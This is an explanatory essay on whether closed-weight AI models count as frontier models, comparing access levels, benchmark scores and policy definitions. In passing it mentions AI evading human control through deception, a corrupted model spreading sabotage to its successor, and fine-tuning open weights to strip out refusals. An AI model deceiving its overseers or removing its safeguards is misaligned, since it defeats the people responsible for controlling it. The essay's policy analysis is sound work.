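# Whether closed-weight AI models count as frontier models, and how outsiders can judge them

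## Closed, open and unreleased models, and why the question arises

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most of today's leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) secret. The developer sells access to the model, restricts it to chosen partners, or uses the model only in-house. Closed models can still be frontier models, because no major definition requires published weights. The definitions in use are based on what a model can do, what harm it could cause, or how much computation went into its training.

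A rule that required frontier models to have open weights would give odd results, because it would exclude the leading model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading public models on 3 December 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, had the top score. People do dispute which models to compare a closed model with, and how outsiders can check the result.

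### What weights are and what a copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a long series of steps, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions, and by the end they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them each time it runs, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even a model that large is stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy of them has the model.

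Moonshot published those files, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model. A closed-weight model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret, even if it sells or grants access to the model. Customers usually reach a closed model through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. The model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, so customers receive its answers but not its weights.

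Somebody with the weights can run the model privately, so that no prompt or document leaves their own computers, and can also modify it. When Amazon (2026) announced its own open-weight model, Ergo, it said customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Customising often means fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes the weights. A developer may sell some fine-tuning through an API, but it decides what to permit. Somebody with a copy of the weights can change anything about the model, including its trained refusal of dangerous requests.

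Researchers who have a copy of a model can also study its internals. They can record the intermediate numbers it computes while answering a question, look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, and alter those patterns to see how the answer changes. An API normally returns only the output, so only the developer's staff and people they give access to can study a closed model this way.

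Users can also keep an open model permanently once they have downloaded it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later, a US export-control order forced the company to disable Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all users, as Nordqvist reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). The same order could not have deleted downloaded copies from other people's computers. This matters for testing as well as for business, because a tester can return to a downloaded model years later and repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights. With an API, that works only while the developer keeps that version running.

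Open weights also have limits. AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from the stronger term "open-source", which also implies access to such things as the code and training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Few people have the hardware to run a very large model, even when they are free to download it. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three below.

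### Five levels of access

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for judging a particular model. Five levels of access are more useful, ranging from models whose weights anyone may download to models that outsiders cannot use.

The most open models have weights released without meaningful restriction. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports 441,348 downloads of the model by 2 September 2026, almost five times as many as for the larger GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published under its own licence.

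Other developers publish the weights but attach conditions, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December 2026. Anyone may run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo for free, subject to an acceptable use policy. But a company that wants to sell it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). This condition may matter a great deal to a cloud company, but it hardly affects a researcher who wants to test the model.

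Claude Fable 5.2 is available by API and app. Anthropic opened it to all users on 9 November 2026, at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can question the model, but nobody outside Anthropic can download it. Models at this level and at the two open-weight levels are public models, meaning the general public can use them.

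Claude Mythos 5.2 is a partner-only model that Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos instead. The restriction still held at the end of November. Anthropic extended access to American government security teams, but only those that apply and pass verification (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

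Internal-only models are the hardest to illustrate because outsiders mostly learn of them when the developer chooses to mention them. In one well-documented case from the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and planned to hold it back for months while releasing GPT-5 to the public. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney use this case to argue that companies increasingly keep private systems that are well ahead of anything the public can use. Raschka similarly cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores in the December 2026 comparison earlier with private models. It is much less clear how far ahead the private models now are and which companies have them.

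Models also move between access levels, sometimes within days, so a statement about a model's access needs a date. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026, promised to release the weights later, and published them on 4 November. Anthropic first restricted its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations, then began selling a public version with added safeguards in under three months.

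### Three measures of a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The choice of benchmark can change how models rank. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 77.9 to 75.2, but lost on Terminal-Bench Science, 35.7 to 70.2.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best known include the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and the indexes of the company Artificial Analysis. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. These overall scores don't show the unevenness in Amazon's results.

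Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It doesn't measure what the model can do. But more compute and more data have led to predictably better performance, as Schuett explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, so people can use it to flag a model before anyone has tested it. Schuett cites a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which researchers had proposed and a US executive order used in 2023, when every existing model was below it.

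### How "frontier model" entered policy

The term "frontier model" entered policy in 2023, when the leading models were already closed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March without its weights, and Google and Anthropic also sold their best models through apps and APIs.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave the best-known early definition of "frontier model" in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. They wanted to identify the models that governments should regulate for public safety, and they defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could do severe harm, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They suggested looking for very large amounts of training compute as a first way to spot candidates.

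That definition does not depend on whether a model's weights are published. Anderljung and colleagues list APIs, chatbots and open release as ways developers put a model into wide use. They treat the spread of models as an added risk, since people who obtain a model can get round its safeguards. They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Some apply before release, so a model still inside the laboratory can fall within the definition. They conceded that their wording was too imprecise to serve as law.

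The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on the safety and security of advanced models, was founded the same year. Its current membership rule is based on how a model performs compared with others that have been in wide use for at least a year. Schuett records that the vocabulary then spread quickly to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to the British government, which used it for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

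### Three questions that run together

Someone who doubts that a closed model is "really" at the frontier may be asking any of three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

A closed model can count as a frontier model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the opposite rule would be hard to defend. On the day it went on sale in October, with its weights still secret, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights came out twelve days later, in November. Their release let outsiders do far more with the model but did not make it any better at coding or mathematics, so if it was a frontier model in November, it was already one in October.

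Whether a model that only a few people can use sets the frontier for everyone else depends on the comparison set, the group of models against which one judges a candidate. Raschka's chart counts only closed models that the public can use, which suits a reader deciding what to buy or build on. Acharya and Delaney, who worry about theft and about dangerous abilities appearing out of sight, call the unreleased systems the real frontier. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but a ranking of public models can mislead readers who take it as evidence about what the laboratories have in-house.

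It is sensible to distrust a company's claims about its own models, but this affects how confident a verdict should be, not whether closed models can count as frontier models. It also matters much more for some closed models than for others, because outsiders can test some of them without having the weights. Amazon, a competitor, could still test Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on a private set of software tasks, where they scored 85.3 and 78.7, against 65.4 for its own Ergo. Amazon's published comparison does not include Mythos 5.2. In the summer of 2025, outsiders could not test OpenAI's mathematics model at all because it was still in-house.

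## Choosing a definition and applying it

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single definition of frontier AI has won general agreement, and that some critics consider the term hype that distracts from the harms AI already causes. A model can meet one definition of frontier AI and fail another, as Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, did on the day it was released in April 2026.

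### Definitions based on other models

When AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they used "frontier model" for models more capable than the most advanced ones then in existence. Read literally, that definition would have allowed only one member at a time. The Forum now applies a looser rule for membership, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The evidence can come from a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or from tests for dangerous abilities. The Forum deliberately made the rule broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

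At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments about frontier AI. Ravindran and colleagues restate the definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. A model that only matches the leading one therefore counts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the leading developers, with access to information the companies keep secret. To specify which developers the audits would cover, it defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. A system here includes the software around a model, such as the tools it can use.

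The definition of a frontier model doesn't require closed weights, although their audit proposal concentrates on closed-weight models. Much of the proposal deals with getting auditors access to things a company keeps secret, and that problem doesn't always arise when anyone can download the weights.

### The Forum's rule as a formula

Write *S*(*m*) for the score of a model *m*, and *W*(*m*) for the date on which it became widely deployed. Then *m* is a frontier model at time *t* if

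*S*(*m*) > the highest *S*(*j*) among all other models *j* with *W*(*j*) ≤ *t* − 12 months

The right-hand side is the bar. It is the best score among all models that were in wide use by twelve months before the chosen date.

The word "other" matters only for the model whose score the rest must beat. That model is not compared with itself, so it still qualifies as long as it outscores the rest of the list.

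Brundage and colleagues use a nearly equivalent test. A model is no more than a year behind if it does at least as well as the best model of a year ago. If "state of the art" means the best widely deployed model, the two tests differ only when models tie. Brundage and colleagues also call the definitions similar, and say the main difference is that theirs includes systems.

### Applying the rule on 20 April 2026

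The Forum doesn't name specific benchmarks, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can stand in for "a range" of them. Epoch AI publishes a table of ECI scores with the models' release dates.

For 20 April 2026, the list consists of models released by 20 April 2025. The best of them is OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, and its score of 147.27 is the bar. Kimi K2.6 passes with 151.60, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro passes with 157.73. GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in February 2026, scores 146.62 and fails by 0.65.

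No other old model appears to score higher than o3, which sets the bar. OpenAI's o4-mini, released on the same day as o3, comes closest at 146.91, and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 145.07. Epoch has no score for o1-pro, a strengthened version of OpenAI's o1 released in March 2025, but o1 itself scores only 142.83. In the five cases where Epoch scored both an OpenAI model and its later "pro" version, the pro version scored at most 1.6 points higher. A gain that large would put o1-pro at about 144.4, well below o3.

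The scores also have uncertainty ranges. GPT-5.4 Pro's range runs from 155.1 to 165.4, entirely above o3's range of 144.2 to 154.3, so its pass is secure. Kimi K2.6's range, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps with o3's, so its pass is likely but not certain. GLM-5's range is almost the same as o3's, and a gap of 0.65 is far too small to show that GLM-5 is weaker. The formula still gives GLM-5 a plain "no", so anyone who uses it should report the margin along with the verdict.

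GLM-5 could also qualify through an assessment of high-risk capabilities, which the Forum accepts as an alternative to conventional benchmarks. A general-purpose model with a middling ECI score could therefore pass on its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example. Even a passing ECI score doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

The rule is lenient. More than twenty models from nine companies in Epoch's table qualified that day, including GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4. Z.ai was among the nine even though GLM-5 had failed, because its newer GLM-5.1 scored 149.94. This result is sensible for deciding who may join an association, since membership should depend on whether a company can build such models, not on whether each of its products still qualifies.

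### How a model drops out

The bar rises whenever a better model completes twelve months of wide use. The same Epoch scores, with the release date counted as the start of wide use, give this sequence:

| Bar in force from | Model that sets it | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | o1 | 142.83 |
| 25 March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 version) | 145.07 |
| 16 April 2026 | o3 | 147.27 |
| 10 June 2026 | o3-pro | 148.13 |
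| 7 August 2026 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |

GLM-5 was a frontier model under this rule when it came out on 11 February 2026, nearly four points above the bar. It stopped being one nine weeks later, on 16 April. Kimi K2.6 remained one until 18 November, almost seven months after its release. Both lost the status because the bar rose. GPT-5.4 Pro will keep it until at least 23 April 2027, a year after the release of GPT-5.5, the first model in Epoch's table to outscore it. Epoch's scores may shift a little as new benchmark results come in, but a verdict under this rule will still apply only to a particular date.

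The bar rises in uneven jumps, so some verdicts depend on timing. It rose three points between 17 and 18 November 2026, because Gemini 3 Pro was a large advance on anything the public could use before it. A developer whose model scores 152 would have lost frontier status overnight.

### What "widely deployed" changes

The Forum doesn't specify how many users, or what kind of access, make deployment wide. This could have changed the result for GLM-5 on 20 April 2026, because OpenAI had released o3 only four days before the cut-off. If a model needs, say, a week on sale before its deployment counts as wide, o3 could not yet have set the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have set it instead, at 145.07, and GLM-5 would have passed.

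The starting date matters even more when a developer announces a model long before releasing it. Epoch gives 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date, almost four months before its release. GLM-5 was a frontier model for nine weeks only because the definition excludes models the public can't yet use. If announced models counted, o3 would have set the bar from 20 December 2025, before GLM-5 existed, and GLM-5 would never have qualified.

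An internal-only model is the extreme case, because the date *W*(*j*) never arrives. Its score can appear on the left-hand side of the formula but never on the right, so it can qualify as a frontier model without affecting whether any other model qualifies. The mathematics model that OpenAI kept in-house in the summer of 2025 could have met the definition if its general abilities were good enough, but it could not have disqualified any rival for as long as it stayed in-house.

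This lets outsiders calculate the bar from public information, no matter how many secret models exist. If the candidate itself is secret, they lack only its score.

It also has a drawback, which would become more serious if developers released less. If every leading laboratory stopped releasing its best models but kept improving them in private, the bar would stop rising twelve months later. Any company whose model passed that fixed score would then qualify, and would keep qualifying however far ahead the private models moved. The number of "frontier" models would grow while most of them fell further behind the best private models.

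Partner-only models are harder to place because the rule is unclear on whether use by selected organisations counts as wide. The answer could matter for Claude Mythos 5.2. It shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2, so Fable may set much the same bar on ordinary benchmarks. On tests of cyberattack or biology skills, however, Fable's safeguards may lower its score. Mythos would then score higher, but its score wouldn't raise the bar if partner access doesn't count as wide.

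### Stricter comparisons

The Forum's 2023 wording required a model to exceed every existing model. Among the models that Epoch had scored by 20 April 2026, only GPT-5.4 Pro qualifies. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.22, and GPT-5.4 Pro would have stopped qualifying less than two months after its release. A category that holds one model for a few weeks is of little use to an association or a regulator, although it describes what people often mean by "the frontier".

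A deeper problem with the strict wording is that "existing models" may include models that nobody outside the developer can test. In August 2025, GPT-5 had the best ECI of any public model, at 150.00, but OpenAI also had its unreleased mathematics model. Whether GPT-5 exceeded all existing models depended on that model's general ability and on other companies' unreleased models. Outsiders could not have known which model led, and even OpenAI could not have been sure about its rivals. Epoch AI acknowledges the same limit in its own comparisons, since it scores only models with enough public benchmark results and leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable ones.

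The Seoul wording, "match or exceed", avoids the single-winner problem, but whoever applies it must decide how close counts as a match. If "match" means within two ECI points of the leader, five models qualified on 20 April 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex. With a tolerance of three points, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark also qualified. Epoch's uncertainty ranges are wide enough that either tolerance is defensible. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the leader, so it failed under both tolerances, but it passed the Forum's test that same day.

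All seven of the models that qualify were closed, but only because of their scores.

The Seoul wording suits a company's promise about its own newest models, because the company can test a model before release and compare it with the best public ones. It works less well for outsiders compiling a list, who must choose a tolerance and decide whether hidden models count among "the most advanced". The Forum's rule is easier for outsiders to apply when judging whether a closed model belongs among the leaders, provided the answer also gives the model's distance from the best public model. For example, reporting that Kimi K2.6 passed by four points and was six points behind the leader is much more informative than reporting only that it was a frontier model.

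### Who should face an audit

A one-year window is useful for audits because it covers several competing companies. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation, since otherwise careful developers would bear the burden of audits while less careful ones avoided it. They also want auditors to examine internal use as well as public products, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

The definition therefore needs to settle what the window is measured against. Suppose one company's secret model is eighteen months ahead of everyone else's. If that model counts as the state of the art, every other developer is more than a year behind and drops out of the audits, although their models are no safer than before. Measuring against public models, as the Forum does, avoids this. The secret model would still qualify, and an auditor with inside access could determine its score.

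Brundage and colleagues concede several weaknesses, one of which is that a time window depends on the pace of progress. From April 2025 to April 2026 the best ECI of any released model rose by about ten points, so a model could be ten points behind the leader and still be within a year of it. If the best score had risen by only two points, a model would have needed to be within two points of the leader. The narrower window would have excluded some models without making them any less dangerous. When progress speeds up, the window widens and more companies face audits, even if their models' capabilities haven't changed.

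They also point out that general benchmarks can miss a specialized system, since a model trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field but score poorly overall. They suggest that a rule could have several triggers, one for general ability and others for specific risks, and they want any trigger to be easy to revise.

Every definition that compares capabilities has another problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, notes that developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. Comparing scores can therefore help decide what happens before release, but not what precautions a company should take during training. This is one reason lawmakers often use training compute instead, which a developer can estimate in advance.

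### Definitions based on possible harm

The 2023 definition from Anderljung and colleagues counts a highly capable foundation model as frontier if it "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", regardless of how it compares with rival models. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping with weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

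Under a risk definition, a model would stay in the category as it aged. If GLM-5 could help somebody build a weapon in February 2026, it could still do so on 16 April, when a better model completed its year on the market. The number of covered models would tend to grow, because each new generation would add to it and older models would not drop out when better ones appeared. This suits risk control better than a moving window does, but it is a poor way to identify the current leaders, since the category would fill up with old models.

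A definition based on risk can also include models that were never among the best. Anderljung and colleagues expected that, once people had found systems with dangerous abilities, they would learn to recognise other training runs likely to produce them, even when the resulting models were not state of the art. In 2023 they had no such examples to work from, because the models then in use did not seem to have abilities that dangerous. They recommended treating any next-generation model that advanced the state of the art as if it could have such abilities. In practice, their definition began by comparing models, which they intended as a temporary substitute for knowledge of the risks.

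The definition is meant to exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones. A model built only to find toxic molecules would not count, because its harms are intended or at least foreseeable and more targeted laws can deal with them. A general model that somebody could fine-tune for the same purpose would count.

The weakness of this approach is that danger is hard to measure. Anderljung and colleagues could not say where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" lies. LawAI's paper notes that a definition based on risk could exclude a very capable model that is demonstrably safe, but that risk is even harder to measure than capability. The word "could" in the definition adds to the difficulty for closed models. An outsider may be able to show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to display it, but showing that a model could not have one takes much more access. A refusal by the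 public version proves little, because the model may still have the ability behind its safeguards.

The 2023 US executive order on AI counted a model as covered even if the developer supplied it with technical protections against misuse. On that approach, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would get the same classification, since only their protections differ. This approach is sounder if the aim is to decide who should take precautions, because otherwise a developer could avoid the category by pointing to the precautions it exists to require.

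### Definitions based on how well people understand a model

LawAI's paper also discusses what it calls an epistemic element, a test based on what regulators know. New models are worrying partly because nobody can fully predict what they will do. A law could therefore single out the models that regulators do not yet understand, and drop them from the category "once regulators became sufficiently familiar with their capabilities and risks".

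American law already treats chemicals this way. The Toxic Substances Control Act bars anyone from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new. A regulator could keep a similar list of models, but it would need a procedure for deciding when it understood a model well enough to add it, or a measurable proxy for that understanding. LawAI's paper identifies this as the main practical difficulty.

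Access would matter only under this definition. Suppose two models have the same score, but one is open-weight and the other is internal-only. Researchers everywhere can study the open-weight model, so regulators might understand it within months. The internal-only model could remain in the category for years if its developer kept evaluators out. One advantage of this definition is that a company that wanted its model off the list would have a reason to let evaluators in.

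But a familiar model can still be dangerous. The chemical list includes dangerous substances, and a model could likewise leave the frontier category because regulators had established beyond doubt that it helps people make weapons. A regulator would need separate rules for dangers it already understands. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that new techniques can improve a model after its release, so a regulator might have to put a familiar model back in the category if one of them makes it much more capable.

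## Deciding whether restricted and internal models set the frontier

Most of these definitions compare a model with its rivals, so they depend on which rivals count. Some people count every existing model, including those a company has shown to nobody. Others count only models that people can use. Some scientists go further and accept as a standard only models that researchers can inspect and retest.

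### Every model that exists

Acharya and Delaney argue that companies' internal models set the frontier, mainly because of timing. Companies use a leading model internally for months before releasing it, and by then it may already have new skills in hacking or weapon design. Staff may also be using it to write code and run experiments for its successor, which could speed up the company's research before any customer sees the model.

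Timing also matters for security. A thief who wants to catch up with the leading developers, rather than follow behind them, has to steal a model while it is still internal. Sabotage could also spread further before release, since a corrupted model that helps train the next one could pass on its faults. Anyone who tracks only released models will notice these risks late.

As with the Forum's 2023 wording, nobody can apply this standard in full, because each company knows only its own secret models. Even with complete access, it would be unclear which versions of a model to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the developer's report on the models' tests, capabilities and safeguards, describes "snapshots" of a model taken at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The most capable model in the world on a given day might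 be a snapshot that nobody has tested yet.

This doesn't refute Acharya and Delaney, whose main aim is to get governments better information about internal models. But it means their definition of the frontier is more useful for deciding what companies should disclose than for naming a leader. Outsiders can name only the best model they know of, which depends on what developers choose to reveal.

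### The best model people can use

For most economic effects and most misuse by outsiders, the frontier that matters is the best model people can get. An employer can't use a model it can't buy, and a criminal can't misuse one without getting access to it or stealing it. Independent testers can also compare available models under similar conditions, which they can't do with a model they have never used.

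*Best unreleased frontier model* (2026), from the small tracking site thedreamers.us, keeps restricted models out of its public ranking and records them separately when they beat the public leader. It advises readers to treat a restricted leader as a "horizon signal" until they can get access on definite terms.

But a restricted model can affect people who never use it. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. Those organisations' customers also had a stake in the result. A ranking of public models would have missed this effect. This weakens the claim that effects depend on public access, but not the case for fair comparison.

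### A standard that scientists can inspect

In 2023 the leading language model was GPT-4, and researchers who compared their own models with it could not give others a way to replicate the comparison. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, by Willison, quotes and summarises an essay in which Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, objected to this. A baseline is a model that a new method has to beat. Rogers proposed that whatever is not "open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline". Under her proposal, reviewers could not require a comparison with GPT-4, though researchers could still choose to make one.

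OpenAI released Codex, a closed model for writing code, in August 2021, and nearly a hundred papers used it. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) cites Codex as an example of how closed models can leave researchers with studies that nobody can reproduce. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights, so a good deal of research would be impossible if only closed models existed.

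*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) develops the objection in more detail. Developers change closed models, sometimes without notice. On one test of whether a number is prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A closed service may also contain hidden instructions, filters or search tools, so a researcher can't tell how much of a result comes from the language model. It usually returns only text, which rules out many tests that need the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that readers should not take claims that a closed model has state-of-the-art performance at face value unless the researchers have dealt with these problems.

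The best reply to a strict version of Rogers's rule is that a closed model's success can show that some system can do the task. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof and a proof checker accepts it, outsiders can know the proof works without seeing the weights. Michaelov and colleagues therefore allow closed models as an upper baseline, "however unstable", for measuring more open ones. They also recommend studying closed products in research on how AI affects its users.

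Rogers's rule works well for deciding what a reviewer may demand of a paper, but it fails as a way to find the most capable model, because a result that is hard to reproduce can still be true. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language and computing, addresses only the reviewing question and tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

### Whether an API makes a model public

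An outsider can use a model through an API but can't examine it. The table below applies Michaelov and colleagues' analysis to the questions that someone judging a model is likely to ask.

| Question | With an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do this task at all? | Yes, if someone can check the answer | Yes |
| How well does it score today? | Yes, for the whole service | Yes, for the model itself |
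| Will a repeat next year use the same model? | Only if the provider keeps that version running | Yes, with a saved copy |
| How likely did it consider other answers? | Rarely, and only in part | Yes |
| Why did it beat another model? | No | Sometimes |
| What happens inside it? | No | Yes, though an explanation may need more |
| What data did it learn from? | No | No, unless the developer publishes the data |

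A score for the whole service is a problem for a scientist who wants to study the language model alone, but it matters much less to a buyer, who will get the hidden instructions and filters along with the model. An API therefore gives outsiders most of what they need to judge which public model is best.

A released model doesn't always behave the same way for everyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards redirected questions on certain subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that this happened automatically in the app but not by default in the API. A tester using the API and a customer using the app could therefore get different results from the same question.

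Anthropic further narrows access by forbidding customers to use Claude to develop competing models. It also gave Fable 5 a safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models. At launch this safeguard degraded Fable's answers on the subject, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two days later Anthropic revised the system card, which now describes switching such requests to an Opus model. A rival laboratory could therefore buy access to Fable 5 without getting its full help with the research that Acharya and Delaney worry about most.

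Access can also depend on nationality. The export-control order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 covered foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. If it had been able to check, Fable 5 would have stayed public for Americans and been closed to everyone else.

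Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute when access was cut off. The 36th attempt got a reply, and the 37th got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored worldwide access on 1 July. Fable 5 was thus public on 11 June, unavailable to the public on 20 June, and public again in July, though the underlying model had not changed.

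Price also limits access, but less strictly. A week after that return, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use, but it postponed the change after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). A tester's cost depends on the length of the tasks. If each task uses 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens, as thedreamers.us assumes in its cost estimates, then at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, a task costs $0.80 + $1.20 = $2, and a thousand tasks cost $2,000. That is a much greater expense for a student than for a company, but it doesn't make the model private.

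A model can reasonably be called public if anyone who signs up and pays can use it, without the developer choosing customers individually. An API that meets this test lets the public use the model but not inspect it, so Rogers's objection stands. Because access can end and whole countries can be excluded, anyone who calls a model public should give a date and name any large group that can't use it.

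### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable passes that test, but Claude Mythos fails it because organisations have to apply and Anthropic decides whom to admit. In September 2026 it was admitting only certain US organisations to Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as did the earlier pairs. In June Anthropic called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two configurations with the same weights, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards".

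Most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they stopped Fable from answering and the app passed the request to Opus 4.8. They also checked for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Mythos 5 ran with some of these safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

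The effect on scores depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives separate scores for the current pair on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, with 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Amazon's comparison put Fable at 70.2 on a test of that name, so two published scores for Fable differ by more than Anthropic's scores for Fable and Mythos. On tests of cybersecurity and protein design, however, Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores, such as 89.6% for rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. General users can't count on that performance from Fable, because its safeguards send many such queries to weaker models.

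People who count every model would call Mythos 5.2 the frontier only provisionally, as the best model known to exist, because Anthropic or a rival may have a better one in-house. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 "the world's most powerful model" and notes that Fable 5.2 is the same model underneath.

Those who count only usable models would say Fable 5.2 sets the frontier, since it led Raschka's comparison of public models on 3 December. Their answer is less certain for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's table can't resolve it because its cybersecurity scores for the current Claude models come from Mythos or from Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

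Under the scientists' standard, neither Claude model qualifies, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads as the best open-weight model. Research on how training data shapes a model may need a model weaker than Kimi. Michaelov and colleagues point to families such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also publish the data and training code.

Counting Mythos as a separate model from Fable can mislead, because the two share their weights. thedreamers.us lists Mythos 5 as the last restricted model to beat the public leader, with 83.4 points on 1 September. The public leader that day was Fable 5, with 83.1. Readers could easily mistake the entry for evidence that Anthropic was holding back a better model.

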